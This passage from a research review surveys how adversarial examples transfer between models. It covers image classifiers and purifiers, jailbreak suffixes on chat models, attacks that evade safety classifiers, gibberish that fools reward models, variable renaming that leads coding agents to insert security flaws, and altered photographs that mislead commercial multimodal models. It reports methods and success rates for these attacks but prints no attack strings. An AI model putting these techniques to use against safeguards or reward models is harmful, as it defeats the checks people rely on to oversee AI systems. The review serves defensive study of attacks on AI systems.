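Normalising helps because adversarially trained models resist even white-box attacks, which keeps all the raw success rates low. Examples from Swin-B fooled ViT-B on only 13.6% of the images, but a white-box attack, with full access to ViT-B, fooled it on only 42.0%. The transferred attack therefore succeeded about a third as often as the white-box attack (a ratio of 0.32). Demontis and colleagues used the same kind of ratio for handwritten digits.

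Normalising the rates changes some comparisons. Transferred examples fooled ResNet-50 about four times as often as ConvNeXt-B, but the normalised rates differ by less than a factor of two because ConvNeXt-B is harder to fool in general.

But the normalised rate also depends on the strength of the white-box attack, and a weak one makes transfer look more complete than it is. With OPS, examples from Swin-B fooled ViT-B on 13.8% of the images, about as often as before. But OPS was a much weaker white-box attack on ViT-B, succeeding only 17.4% of the time, so the normalised rate rises to 0.79. Normalised rates are therefore comparable only when the same attack produced them.

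Across the twelve pairs in the matrix, the normalised rate averages 0.18. Between standard models at the same budget, plain gradient descent transferred 2.8% of the time. White-box attacks on standard models usually succeed almost every time, so the normalised rate for standard models would be about 0.03. Adversarially trained models are harder to fool, but they share more of their remaining weaknesses.

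#### Sensitivity maps

To locate this weakness, the researchers drew "adversarial sensitivity maps", which have one entry for each colour value of each pixel in an image. An entry is +1 if raising the value would noticeably increase the model's loss, −1 if lowering it would, and 0 if neither would. They compared two models' maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

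Suppose two models have these maps for six pixel values:

(+1, 0, −1, +1, 0, 0) and (+1, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1)

The two maps each have three sensitive values and agree on two of them, so their similarity is 2/3. This measure is a cruder form of gradient alignment because it ignores how sensitive each value is. The researchers preferred it because adversarially trained models have gradients close to zero at most pixels, and ordinary gradient comparison still counts those small values.

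Averaged over 100 images, similarity was near zero between standard models and between standard and adversarially trained models, but consistently positive between adversarially trained models. The normalised transfer rates followed the same pattern. The adversarially trained models' maps also concentrated on the objects in the photographs, while the standard models' sensitive pixels were scattered. The maps aren't fully independent evidence, because they come from the same gradients that the attack follows, but they show which parts of the image several models are sensitive to.

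#### The same architecture with different training

The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture but different training, so comparing them separates the two effects. Examples made by plain gradient descent on the standard network fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, and those made on the adversarially trained network fooled the standard one 5.6% of the time. None of the seven attacks had a transfer rate above 6.4% in either direction. Examples made on an adversarially trained ViT-B, which has a very different architecture, fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 7.4% of the time, about 18 times as often as those made on the standard ResNet-50.

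A shared architecture is therefore not enough to make examples transfer. But the test cannot show that architecture is unimportant, because it did not include a second standard ResNet-50 for comparison.

The researchers found a similar split in a system that answers questions about images. They kept the language model the same and changed only the image encoder, using standard CLIP and three adversarially trained encoders. At a perturbation size of 4/255, examples made with CLIP fooled the systems with adversarially trained encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Examples made with one adversarially trained encoder fooled the others 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% for white-box attacks. All four encoders had the same architecture, so architecture cannot explain the difference.

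### Defences that clean the image

Another kind of defence, called purification, is meant to remove an adversarial change before the classifier receives the image. Simple purifiers blur or compress the image. Others use a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it, ideally along with the adversarial change.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests eight purifiers, each in front of the same standard ResNet-50. With a budget of 4/255, an attack that ignored the purifier succeeded on 5.0% to 32.8% of the images. The researchers then made adversarial examples through a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion model called DDIM, and these succeeded against the other eight on 58.0% to 96.2% of the images. The average across the eight was 79.5%. The researchers report 80.4%, which also includes the classifier with no purifier.

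The 80.4% success rate is much higher than any transfer rate between classifiers at the same budget, mainly because the surrogate and the target shared a classifier and the attacker had full access to it. The researchers fixed the classifier to isolate the effect of the purifiers. They point out that sharing it did not guarantee success, because examples made through a simple averaging filter succeeded less than 10% of the time against three of the five diffusion purifiers. Purifiers add little protection once an attacker has the classifier, but an outside attacker would usually have to guess the classifier as well, so the 80.4% rate would be a poor estimate of transfer between two separately built systems.

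A few of the successful attacks may also be ordinary errors, because the purifiers caused the classifier to misclassify an average of 7.3% of the images even without an attack.

Adversarial examples transferred far more often from strong purifiers to weak ones than the reverse. Examples made through DDIM defeated the averaging filter 94.2% of the time, but examples made through the averaging filter defeated DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, only 7.4% of the time. The researchers attribute this to weak purifiers leaving many pixels open to attack. An example made through a weak purifier can depend on pixels that a stronger one will smooth over, whereas an example that survives a strong purifier usually survives a weak one.

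Some purifiers have no usable gradient, so the researchers built sensitivity maps from the purifiers' responses to random noise. An entry is 0 if the purified pixel hardly changes, −1 if it always shifts in the same direction whatever the noise, and +1 if its response depends on the noise. Every pair of purifiers had a positive similarity, but this is weaker evidence than it was for the classifiers because +1 and −1 need not be equally common. If two purifiers each gave +1 to an independently chosen random 80% of the pixels and −1 to the rest, their maps would have an average similarity of 0.36.

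### Do adversarially trained surrogates transfer better?

*Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, answers yes for both standard and adversarially trained targets. The researchers trained adversarial versions of 36 architectures. They tested transfer with four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger models as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, in per cent, on 2,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255. Lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

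| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 64.3 | 78.3 |
| Adversarially trained | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Standard | 48.1 | 32.9 |

The researchers kept images that a target already misclassified, which makes the adversarially trained targets look more vulnerable than they are. Compared with accuracy on unaltered images, adversarial examples made with adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both kinds of target, 51 and 52 percentage points. Examples made with standard surrogates lowered it by 45 points for standard targets but only 16 for adversarially trained ones. Using an adversarially trained surrogate instead of a standard one therefore strengthened the attack greatly against adversarially trained targets but only slightly against standard targets.

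In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) found the opposite for standard targets. They tested nine attacks on 181 models, some standard and some defended by adversarial training or other means. Their perturbation budgets were smaller, 4/255 on ImageNet photographs and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. To allow for existing errors, they subtracted each group's error rate on unaltered images. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the error rate on average. The defended case used a moderately robust surrogate.

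| Surrogate → target | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard → standard | 71.4 | 33.2 |
| Defended → standard | 20.9 | 8.2 |
| Standard → defended | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Defended → defended | 9.0 | 4.2 |

In both sets of experiments, defended surrogates work better against defended targets. The difference in budget probably explains part of the disagreement over standard targets. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested the same pairs of models at two budgets in its question-answering systems. Examples from the adversarially trained encoders fooled the system with the standard encoder 0.8% to 2.4% of the time at 4/255 and 28.2% to 31.0% of the time at 16/255. Transfer from CLIP to the adversarially trained encoders stayed below 1% at both budgets.

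The strength of the adversarial training may matter too. For targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, Springer and colleagues used surrogate ResNet-50 models that other researchers had trained to resist changes of different overall lengths. Training against a length of just 0.1 raised transfer to VGG-16 from 40.0% to 78.8% and transfer to a vision transformer from 3.9% to 33.4%. With a length of 1, transfer to VGG-16 fell to 62.4%, while transfer to the transformer rose slightly to 36.0%. Against adversarially trained targets, transfer kept improving as the surrogates became more robust.

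The proposed explanation involves non-robust features, the fragile patterns that standard models rely on. A lightly trained surrogate still uses many of these patterns, but a heavily trained one ignores most of them, so attacks made using it no longer alter them. This hypothesis fits the fall in transfer to standard convolutional networks and the continued rise in transfer to adversarially trained ones.

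Most benchmarks have used only standard surrogates, which Fenaux and colleagues say understates the threat to defended models. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from a standard surrogate raised defended models' error rate by 4.61 points, and the best from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19, or 3.73 times as much. For ImageNet, they estimate a factor of 2.15. These ratios are large partly because attacks from standard surrogates add so little error to defended models. Even the best attack on defended ImageNet models raised their error rate by only about 8 points, compared with an average of 33 when standard surrogates were used against standard models.

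An attacker who knows whether the target has a defence can choose a matching surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this choice as a game and found that, for any one attack, this knowledge gained the attacker at most 1.04 points. An attacker who does not know would usually do best to assume that the target has a defence.

Among defended surrogates, the more robust ones did not clearly produce more transferable adversarial examples. Fenaux and colleagues compared ten of them on CIFAR-10, and the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and the success of its adversarial examples against other defended models was between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

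### Which kind of similarity predicts transfer

Even targeted attacks can transfer well when almost everything about two models is the same. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18 networks, a single pattern of pixel changes had to move 20 images from one class to another chosen class. The pattern worked on the other networks at rates similar to or slightly lower than on the original network. Finding out which differences between models reduce transfer most is harder.

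In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested whether adversarial examples transfer more often between networks with similar internal representations. They compared 20 convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely two networks agree on which images are alike and gives a score from 0 to 1. They found no consistent correlation between this score and transfer rates, but all the pairs scored between 0.32 and 0.57, which left little variation to test.

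A decision tree seemed to do better. It predicted 96% of transfer rates to within one percentage point for targeted attacks that need only a model's outputs, but only about 3% for attacks that use gradients. The tree also received the number of layers in each network, which may have been enough to identify many of the 20 networks. Since the same networks appeared in both the training and the test pairs, the tree could have learned how vulnerable each one usually was without using similarity.

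The underlying transfer rates are also puzzling. Klause and Bunzel report that targeted gradient descent transferred 75% of the time and the untargeted version only 46%, although any image classified as the chosen wrong label is also misclassified. Their study is weak evidence either way on whether internal similarity predicts transfer.

There is better evidence that architecture matters. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measured transfer between 69 ImageNet classifiers with perturbations of up to 8/255, counting only images that both models in a pair classified correctly. They averaged transfer in both directions into one similarity score per pair, then tested which of 13 design choices best predicted that score. The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, was the best predictor. The design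 of the input layer mattered about as much as other basic design choices, such as the activation function.

When Hwang and colleagues grouped models by how adversarial examples transferred between them, the groups did not always match the broad labels "convolutional network" and "transformer". The convolutional network ConvNeXt-T was grouped with several transformers, including Swin-T. Like them, it starts by cutting the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels. One version of the vision transformer, which uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels, was grouped with several convolutional networks.

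Hwang and colleagues could learn little about the effect of training because they chose models of similar accuracy and left out those with unusual training, such as distillation or extra data. *Defense That Attacks* varied both architecture and training. The table shows its results for one target architecture, DenseNet-201, with two surrogates, the closely related DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer. Each cell gives the target's accuracy in per cent.

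| Surrogate | Standard DenseNet-201 | Adversarially trained DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 74.80 | 64.10 |
| DenseNet-121, standard | 8.45 | 46.60 |
| DenseNet-121, adversarially trained | 11.95 | 6.85 |
| ViT-Tiny, standard | 34.25 | 48.70 |
| ViT-Tiny, adversarially trained | 24.45 | 25.05 |

Against the standard target, the surrogate's architecture mattered more than its training, and adversarial examples from both versions of DenseNet-121 were far more effective than those from either transformer. Against the adversarially trained target, an adversarially trained transformer was a much better surrogate than a standard DenseNet-121, even though the DenseNet's architecture closely resembled the target's. For each target, the most effective surrogate matched it in both architecture and training.

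## Experiments with language models and text classifiers

An attacker can change a pixel very slightly, but can't make such small changes to text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so the attacker has to swap, add or remove whole tokens. The attacker can use the gradient to find promising swaps, but then has to test them. For text, the perturbation budget is usually a limit on the number of added tokens or a rule that the text must keep its meaning.

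Success is also harder to judge. Most experiments on chat models use jailbreaks, which are changes to a harmful request meant to make the model comply when it should refuse. Someone has to decide whether each written answer gives harmful help, and with thousands of answers the judge is usually another language model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found 98.65% agreement between their judge and people. Weaker judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, warn that such judges overestimate transfer.

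Chance also affects the results, because chat models usually choose their words partly at random. When Angell and colleagues collected ten answers to each input, the judge's scores for nearly one input in five ranged from harmless to fully harmful. If a jailbreak works on 10% of attempts, a test with one answer will usually record a failure, but ten answers will include at least one success 65% of the time. Transfer rates are therefore hard to compare between experiments that collected different numbers of answers.

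### The dispute over universal suffixes

Wallace, Feng and colleagues showed in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) that a short, often meaningless phrase could make a text classifier mislabel many inputs, and that these phrases also worked on other models. Zou, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to chat models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They reported that suffixes (strings of tokens added to the end of a harmful request) found using open models also worked on models they had not used in the search. Meade, Patel and Reddy, however, found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) that transfer was unreliable, especially to models trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers.

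Newer experiments suggest that both sides could be right, because the result depends heavily on the target. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) made about 2,000 suffixes on 20 models and tried them all on the same targets. The table shows the success rates (%) for two targets and some of the surrogates.

| Surrogate | Target Mistral-7B | Target Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77 (white-box) | 2 |
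| Llama-3-8B | 31 | 5 (white-box) |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 47 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41 | 2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 23 | 1 |
| All 19 models other than the target | 34.5 | 2.3 |

Against Mistral, the best surrogate was about twice as effective as the worst. The difference between the two targets was much larger, with suffixes from other models succeeding about 15 times as often on Mistral as on Llama-3. Suffixes transferred well to Mistral but hardly at all to Llama-3, so testing only one of them would give a misleading picture of transfer.

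But Llama-3 also resisted white-box attacks. Dividing each target's transfer rate by its white-box rate gives 0.45 for Mistral and 0.47 for Llama-3. These similar ratios suggest that the targets differ mainly in how fragile they are, rather than in how much they share the surrogates' weaknesses, though the Llama-3 figure is rough because it is based on five white-box successes.

Some of the successes on Mistral may have little to do with the suffix. Suffixes made for one request worked on unrelated requests 51.3% of the time, and poorly optimised suffixes did about as well as good ones. Wertheizer and colleagues think that the suffixes all exploit the same direction in Mistral's internal representations. Alternatively, Mistral may answer many of these requests whatever text follows them. The success rate for unaltered requests would help separate the two explanations, as error rates on unaltered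 images do for image classifiers. The success rate also depends on the choice of requests. With a different set of 100 requests and five surrogates, the rate on Mistral was only 11.8%.

When Ball and colleagues compared transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, they left out requests that the target answered without an adversarial suffix. Suffixes made for Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, often worked on Qwen 2.5, but suffixes made for Qwen 2.5 rarely worked on Llama 3.2. Adversarial examples for image purifiers also transferred better from strong defences to weak ones than the reverse.

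To find out what makes a suffix effective, Ball and colleagues made 10,000 suffixes on each of four models and tried them on requests they were not made for. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the original one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. They could predict success better from how far the suffix moved the model's internal representation away from its "refusal direction", the difference between its average representations of harmful and harmless requests. When this movement was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success were between 3.6 and 35 times as high, depending on the model. The movement also predicted which suffixes would transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. Too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 to analyse.

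Transfer also occurs between much newer models. *NameTrap* (2026) tests coding agents, programs in which a language model writes and edits code. The researchers renamed variables, which does not change what the code does, to lead the model into adding a known type of security flaw. Names chosen using one model caused the flaw at least once on another model in 51.9% of model pairs for one agent, and in 70.0% and 73.3% for two others. In about a quarter of the pairs across all three agents, the names worked better on the second model than on the one used to choose them. However, these percentages include weak transfer, because a pair counts even if the names worked only once. For example, names chosen using Claude Haiku 4.5 with one agent caused the flaw on all ten models tested, but the success rate ranged from 5% to 55%.

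### Predicting which jailbreaks transfer

Angell and colleagues asked whether jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar internal representations. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their 10,329 adversarial inputs came from an existing benchmark that applies 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests. They collected ten answers from each model to each input, about two million in total. A language model scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or an irrelevant reply) to 1 (full help with the harmful request).

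From the ten scores, s₁ to s₁₀, they calculated two numbers for each input and model:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the highest of s₁, …, s₁₀

Strength measures how reliably a jailbreak works. A jailbreak counted as successful on the target if its highest score in ten attempts there was at least 0.5.

The researchers measured similarity using only harmless prompts, so that the models' training to refuse would not affect the result. They gave each model the same 10,000 everyday instructions and recorded its internal representation of each one. For every instruction, they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly, which are the instruction's "nearest neighbours". The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours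 on average, their similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. Unrelated lists would have a similarity of about 0.005. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5.

To test how well strength on the surrogate predicts success on the target, the researchers used AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the surrogate than a randomly chosen one that failed, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the surrogate's scores don't help predict success, and 1 means they separate successes from failures perfectly. For each pair of models, the researchers averaged the two AUROCs they got by using each model in turn as the surrogate.

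Among these 20 models, the more similar two were, the better one model's jailbreak scores tended to predict which jailbreaks would succeed on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also had high AUROCs, but no highly similar pair had a low one. Angell and colleagues explain the link with similarity by proposing that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents its input. Two models that group ordinary prompts in the same way are likely to misrepresent the same jailbreaks. Dissimilar models may still agree if some jailbreaks work on almost any model and others on almost none.

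The relationship was clearest among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, and three of those were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The researchers also measured similarity at the layer where it best predicted transfer, which may make the relationship look stronger than it would on new models. AUROC can also be high when few jailbreaks transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 inputs succeeded on a target, and they were the ten strongest on the surrogate, the AUROC would be 1.

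This last point may explain an apparent conflict with Wertheizer and colleagues' results for suffixes. They compared similarity with the success rate itself, using centred kernel alignment, the measure that Klause and Bunzel used for image networks. Within model families, similarity and transfer rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families the correlation was −0.34, so more similar models shared somewhat fewer successful suffixes. A success rate depends heavily on how fragile the target is, which can hide the effect of similarity when the targets are as different as Mistral and Llama-3. The AUROC avoids this problem by comparing only inputs tried on the same target. The two experiments also used different kinds of jailbreak, which could explain some of the difference.

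### Imitating a model's harmless answers

Similar models often have other things in common, such as safety training from the same company, and these could explain why they share jailbreaks, rather than the similarity itself. To test whether making two models more alike increases transfer, Angell and colleagues used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). They measured transfer from the student to the teacher before and after this training.

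The student learned from the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests, so that it would not forget how to refuse. The student never saw how the teacher responded to a harmful request or a jailbreak, so if it became a better surrogate for the teacher, it could not have done so by copying the teacher's refusals or its mistakes on jailbreaks.

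In three pairs of models, Angell and colleagues trained the student to imitate a teacher from a different family. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours in every 100. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more successful on the teacher in all three pairs, at every threshold for a "strong" jailbreak from 0.5 to 0.9. New suffixes made on the student after distillation also transferred better. The researchers show the rise in transfer only in graphs, so its direction is clearer than its exact size.

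The researchers changed the student themselves and compared it with its earlier version, so the result is causal evidence that distillation increases transfer. It is weaker evidence that similarity causes the increase, because similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different course. The researchers suggest that the two differed because they measured similarity at only one layer.

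There may also be a selection effect. The transfer measure averages over jailbreaks that are strong on the student, and this group changes during training. If the extra refusals made the student harder to jailbreak, only the most powerful jailbreaks would still count as strong, and these would probably do better on any target. Training the same student on a third model's answers would help rule this out.

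Wertheizer and colleagues tried to defend models by making them less similar. They retrained Mistral so that its representations of harmful requests differed from another model's, and the success rate of attacks, including those made on the original Mistral, fell from 36.6% to 1.1%. But the training also pushed the model towards refusal. When they removed the part that reduced similarity and kept the rest, transfer fell to zero, although the model also refused many more harmless requests. The result therefore does not show that reducing similarity caused the drop in transfer.

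### Safety classifiers

Angell and colleagues recommend that developers add safety classifiers, separate from the chat model, to check requests and answers. Using several classifiers helps less if the same altered text gets past all of them, and most published results do not directly measure whether it does.

For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) selected harmful texts that five leading classifiers had all flagged, then altered them to try to evade detection. On average, the attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time against WildGuard, 64.5% against LLM Guard, 67.7% against Aegis Defensive, 77.6% against MDJudge 2 and 92.8% against Granite Guardian. Since every classifier had flagged the original texts, errors that existed before the attacks cannot explain these results. All five classifiers are fragile, but the separate rates are little help in determining whether they share a weakness.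 Even if all five had judged the same altered texts, the share that got past all of them could be anywhere from zero to 19.8%.

*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) comes closer to testing for shared weakness. The researchers used the chat model Llama 3.1 8B to make adversarial prompts and tried them on two versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's moderation tools. On average, the prompts got past each classifier about 82% of the time. If all four classifiers received the same prompts, at least 28% of the prompts must have got past all of them, because the classifiers caught an average of 18% each and so at most 72% together.

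Some of those prompts might have gone undetected without any alteration. OpenAI's older text-moderation tool missed the most. Even before any attack, it caught at most 7.1% of Kang and colleagues' harmful texts in any domain, although those texts are harder to recognise than typical harmful requests.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, measured transfer between four classifiers that check images together with text. Their attack altered harmless photographs to look unsafe, so that the classifier would block legitimate requests. The altered images fooled the classifier they were made on 75.6% to 85.9% of the time, but fooled the other three only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time.

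Shi and colleagues attribute the low transfer to differences between the classifiers' image encoders, the components that turn a picture into an internal representation. This explanation fits the earlier results for image classifiers, but the researchers did not compare classifiers with the same encoder. Their attack also tried to match the internal representations of one encoder and did not aim for transfer, so a method designed to transfer might find more shared weaknesses, as with image classifiers. They altered only images, so their results do not show how often altered text would transfer.

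### Reward models

Developers use reward models to score another model's answers, usually to guide its training. If a reward model gives high scores to bad answers, training can lead the other model to produce them. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested two reward models from the Skywork series, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. They trained a language model to produce text that would get a high score from the reward model once a fixed scrambling of the tokens had turned it into gibberish. The attack used only the reward model's scores, not its internal workings.

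They tested two ways of scrambling on 100 new prompts, with eight responses to each. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the percentage of responses that scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Response | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1.0%) |
| Trained gibberish, one scrambling | 33.64 (97.6%) | 16.86 (97.9%) |
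| Trained gibberish, another scrambling | 43.78 (100%) | 14.81 (92.9%) |

Random tokens scored badly, so the reward models do not simply favour unfamiliar text. The patterns that earned high scores could also be very specific. In one test on the Llama-based model, the gibberish scored below GPT-5's average when cut to 1,792 tokens, but its score jumped from about 7 to more than 30 at the full 2,048.

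Zhang and colleagues attacked the two reward models separately and did not test one model's gibberish on the other, so their results show that both models are fragile but not that they share a weakness. Sometimes an attack does not even transfer to new problems on the same model. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a reward model for mathematics that scored some solutions higher when the researchers added certain tokens, but the same tokens did not raise scores on new problems.

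*Multi-Faceted Attack* (2025) provides better evidence of a shared weakness. Three reward models scored the same pairs of answers. For answers from GPT-4.1, they scored one type of harmful answer above a refusal in 87.5%, 95.0% and 97.5% of cases, so all three must have done so for the same pair in at least 80% of cases. The harmful answers were readable, and the three models may all have learned to give higher scores to answers that look helpful.

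None of these experiments shows whether reward models or safety classifiers fail together because they derive from the same base model. A direct test would compare transfer between classifiers that share a base with transfer between classifiers that have different bases, with the rest of their training kept the same. Zhang and colleagues' two reward models could provide part of that comparison, since they belong to the same series but have different bases. If gibberish made for one also fooled the other, a shared base could not explain it.

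## Tests on deployed commercial systems

In a laboratory, researchers usually choose both the surrogate and the target, and the two may share training data or a component. Outsiders testing a commercial system don't know its weights, its training data or how it resizes and compresses images. If adversarial examples still transfer, it isn't because the researchers deliberately matched the two models. But they usually can't find out why the examples transferred.

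### Early tests on hosted classifiers

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported the best-known early tests in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). They attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon, Google and the start-up MetaMind, using only the label that each service gave an image. For each service, they trained a substitute model on those labels and made adversarial examples against it. After 6,400 queries to MetaMind, the examples fooled its classifier 84.24% of the time. After 800 queries to each of the other services, they fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

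These rates are higher than is typical for transfer between independently built models. The attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, far more than is now usual. The researchers had also supplied the MNIST images that the services used to train the classifiers. Finally, a substitute trained on the target's answers is a kind of distilled copy, which makes it a better surrogate. Angell and colleagues later found the same effect with chat models.

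In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues tested whether laboratory findings held for the image-recognition services of major cloud platforms. Adversarial examples made on the researchers' own models, called surrogates, fooled the services. Laboratory advice about how to make examples transfer was less reliable. Simple surrogates did not necessarily work better, although laboratory results like those of Demontis and colleagues had favoured them, and no single architecture was always the best surrogate.

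Contrary to earlier work, Mao and colleagues also found that transfer depended on the gap between the surrogate's probabilities for the wrong and right labels, rather than the gap between the raw scores used to calculate them. A common attack tries to widen the raw gap. The two gaps can differ when there are many labels. If the wrong label has a raw score of 5, the right label 2 and all others very low scores, the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05. If a third label scores 4.9, the first two probabilities fall to about 0.51 and 0.03, although the raw gap is still 3.

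Changes that were larger overall transferred more often, even when no gradient had guided them. Some of the errors on cloud services may therefore have come from ordinary damage to the images.

### Altered photographs and multimodal models

Most recent tests use multimodal models, which are chat models that also accept images. The newest targets appear in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paired each of 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks with a goal photograph from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They altered the first photograph in each pair, with a budget of 16/255, so that five public surrogates would represent it much like the goal photograph. Three surrogates were versions of the image encoder CLIP. The others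 were DINOv2, another image encoder, and InternVL3-1B, a small multimodal model.

The researchers then asked commercial models to describe the altered photograph. They counted the attack as successful if the description resembled the goal photograph closely enough. The table gives percentage success rates for their new attack and for MPCAttack, the strongest earlier method on average.

| Target | New attack | MPCAttack |
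|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.2 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2 | 72.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 71.3 |

The five newest models, which the researchers tested in August 2026, were the three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The new attack averaged 66.7% on them, and MPCAttack averaged 45.2%.

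As with other targeted attacks, damage to the image is unlikely to explain these successes. Two weaker attacks with the same budget and surrogates had average success rates of only 0.1% and 0.6% on six earlier commercial models. These low rates also suggest that the scoring method rarely matches unrelated scenes by accident.

Newer models were not always harder to fool. The new attack's success rate was lower on GPT-5.6 than on GPT-5.5, and lower on Claude Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8, but it rose slightly from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash. How much a new version seems to have improved also depends on the attack used, and a company that tested only with the older MPCAttack would overestimate its progress. Between GPT-5.5 and the average for the three GPT-5.6 models, MPCAttack's rate fell by more than a third, from 45.3% to 28.8%, while the new attack's fell by about a sixth, from 69.6% to 58.9%.

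We can tell little from the separate rates about whether the models fail on the same photographs. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash received the same 1,000 pairs, so at least 56.8% of the pairs must have fooled both (75.6 + 81.2 − 100). But if their errors were independent, we would expect 61.4% to fool both, so these rates are not evidence that the errors are linked.

### Scoring success by text similarity

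A description has no single correct wording, so another language model again acts as the judge. The target model describes both the altered photograph and the goal photograph, and the judge compares the two descriptions. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the judge, GPT-4o, scored each pair from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (nearly identical in meaning), and a score of at least 0.5 counted as success.

That threshold is lenient. Under the judge's instructions, two descriptions of the same subject should score from 0.5 to 0.7 if they differ in perspective or one lacks details, and at least 0.7 if their core meaning agrees. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the same scoring instructions, budget and surrogates, and reported success rates, in per cent, at several thresholds.

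| Target | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 81.4 | 73.7 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 40.8 | 31.8 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3 | 58.1 | 49.0 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2 | 50.5 | 41.3 | 25.5 |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2 | 51.4 | 41.9 | 25.0 |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 49.6 | 30.7 |
| Average | 75.1 | 57.0 | 47.9 | 30.5 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes about a third of the successes on average, and nearly half of those on GPT-5.4. Jia and colleagues report results for their five newest targets only at 0.5, but the results for Claude 4.6 allow a rough estimate at 0.7. The attack's success rate on Claude 4.6 at 0.5 (69.2%) and its average similarity score (0.543) are close to the averages for those five targets (66.7% and 0.542). If the scores are spread similarly, the attack would succeed on the five about 40% of the time at 0.7.

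A stricter threshold is not always more accurate, because two correct descriptions of the same photograph can mention different details. Comparing several descriptions of one unaltered photograph would show how high a score to expect from a perfect attack.

The score also doesn't show whether a model's answer mentions something odd about the image. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a photograph of a toy fire engine to resemble geese on water, and Gemini 3.1 described a surreal composite of a duck and a toy-like structure. When they altered a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field, Qwen 3.5 mentioned the sheep but called the scene digitally manipulated. Those answers would give a reader reason to distrust the image, but a judge told to look for the same subject may still give them a high score.

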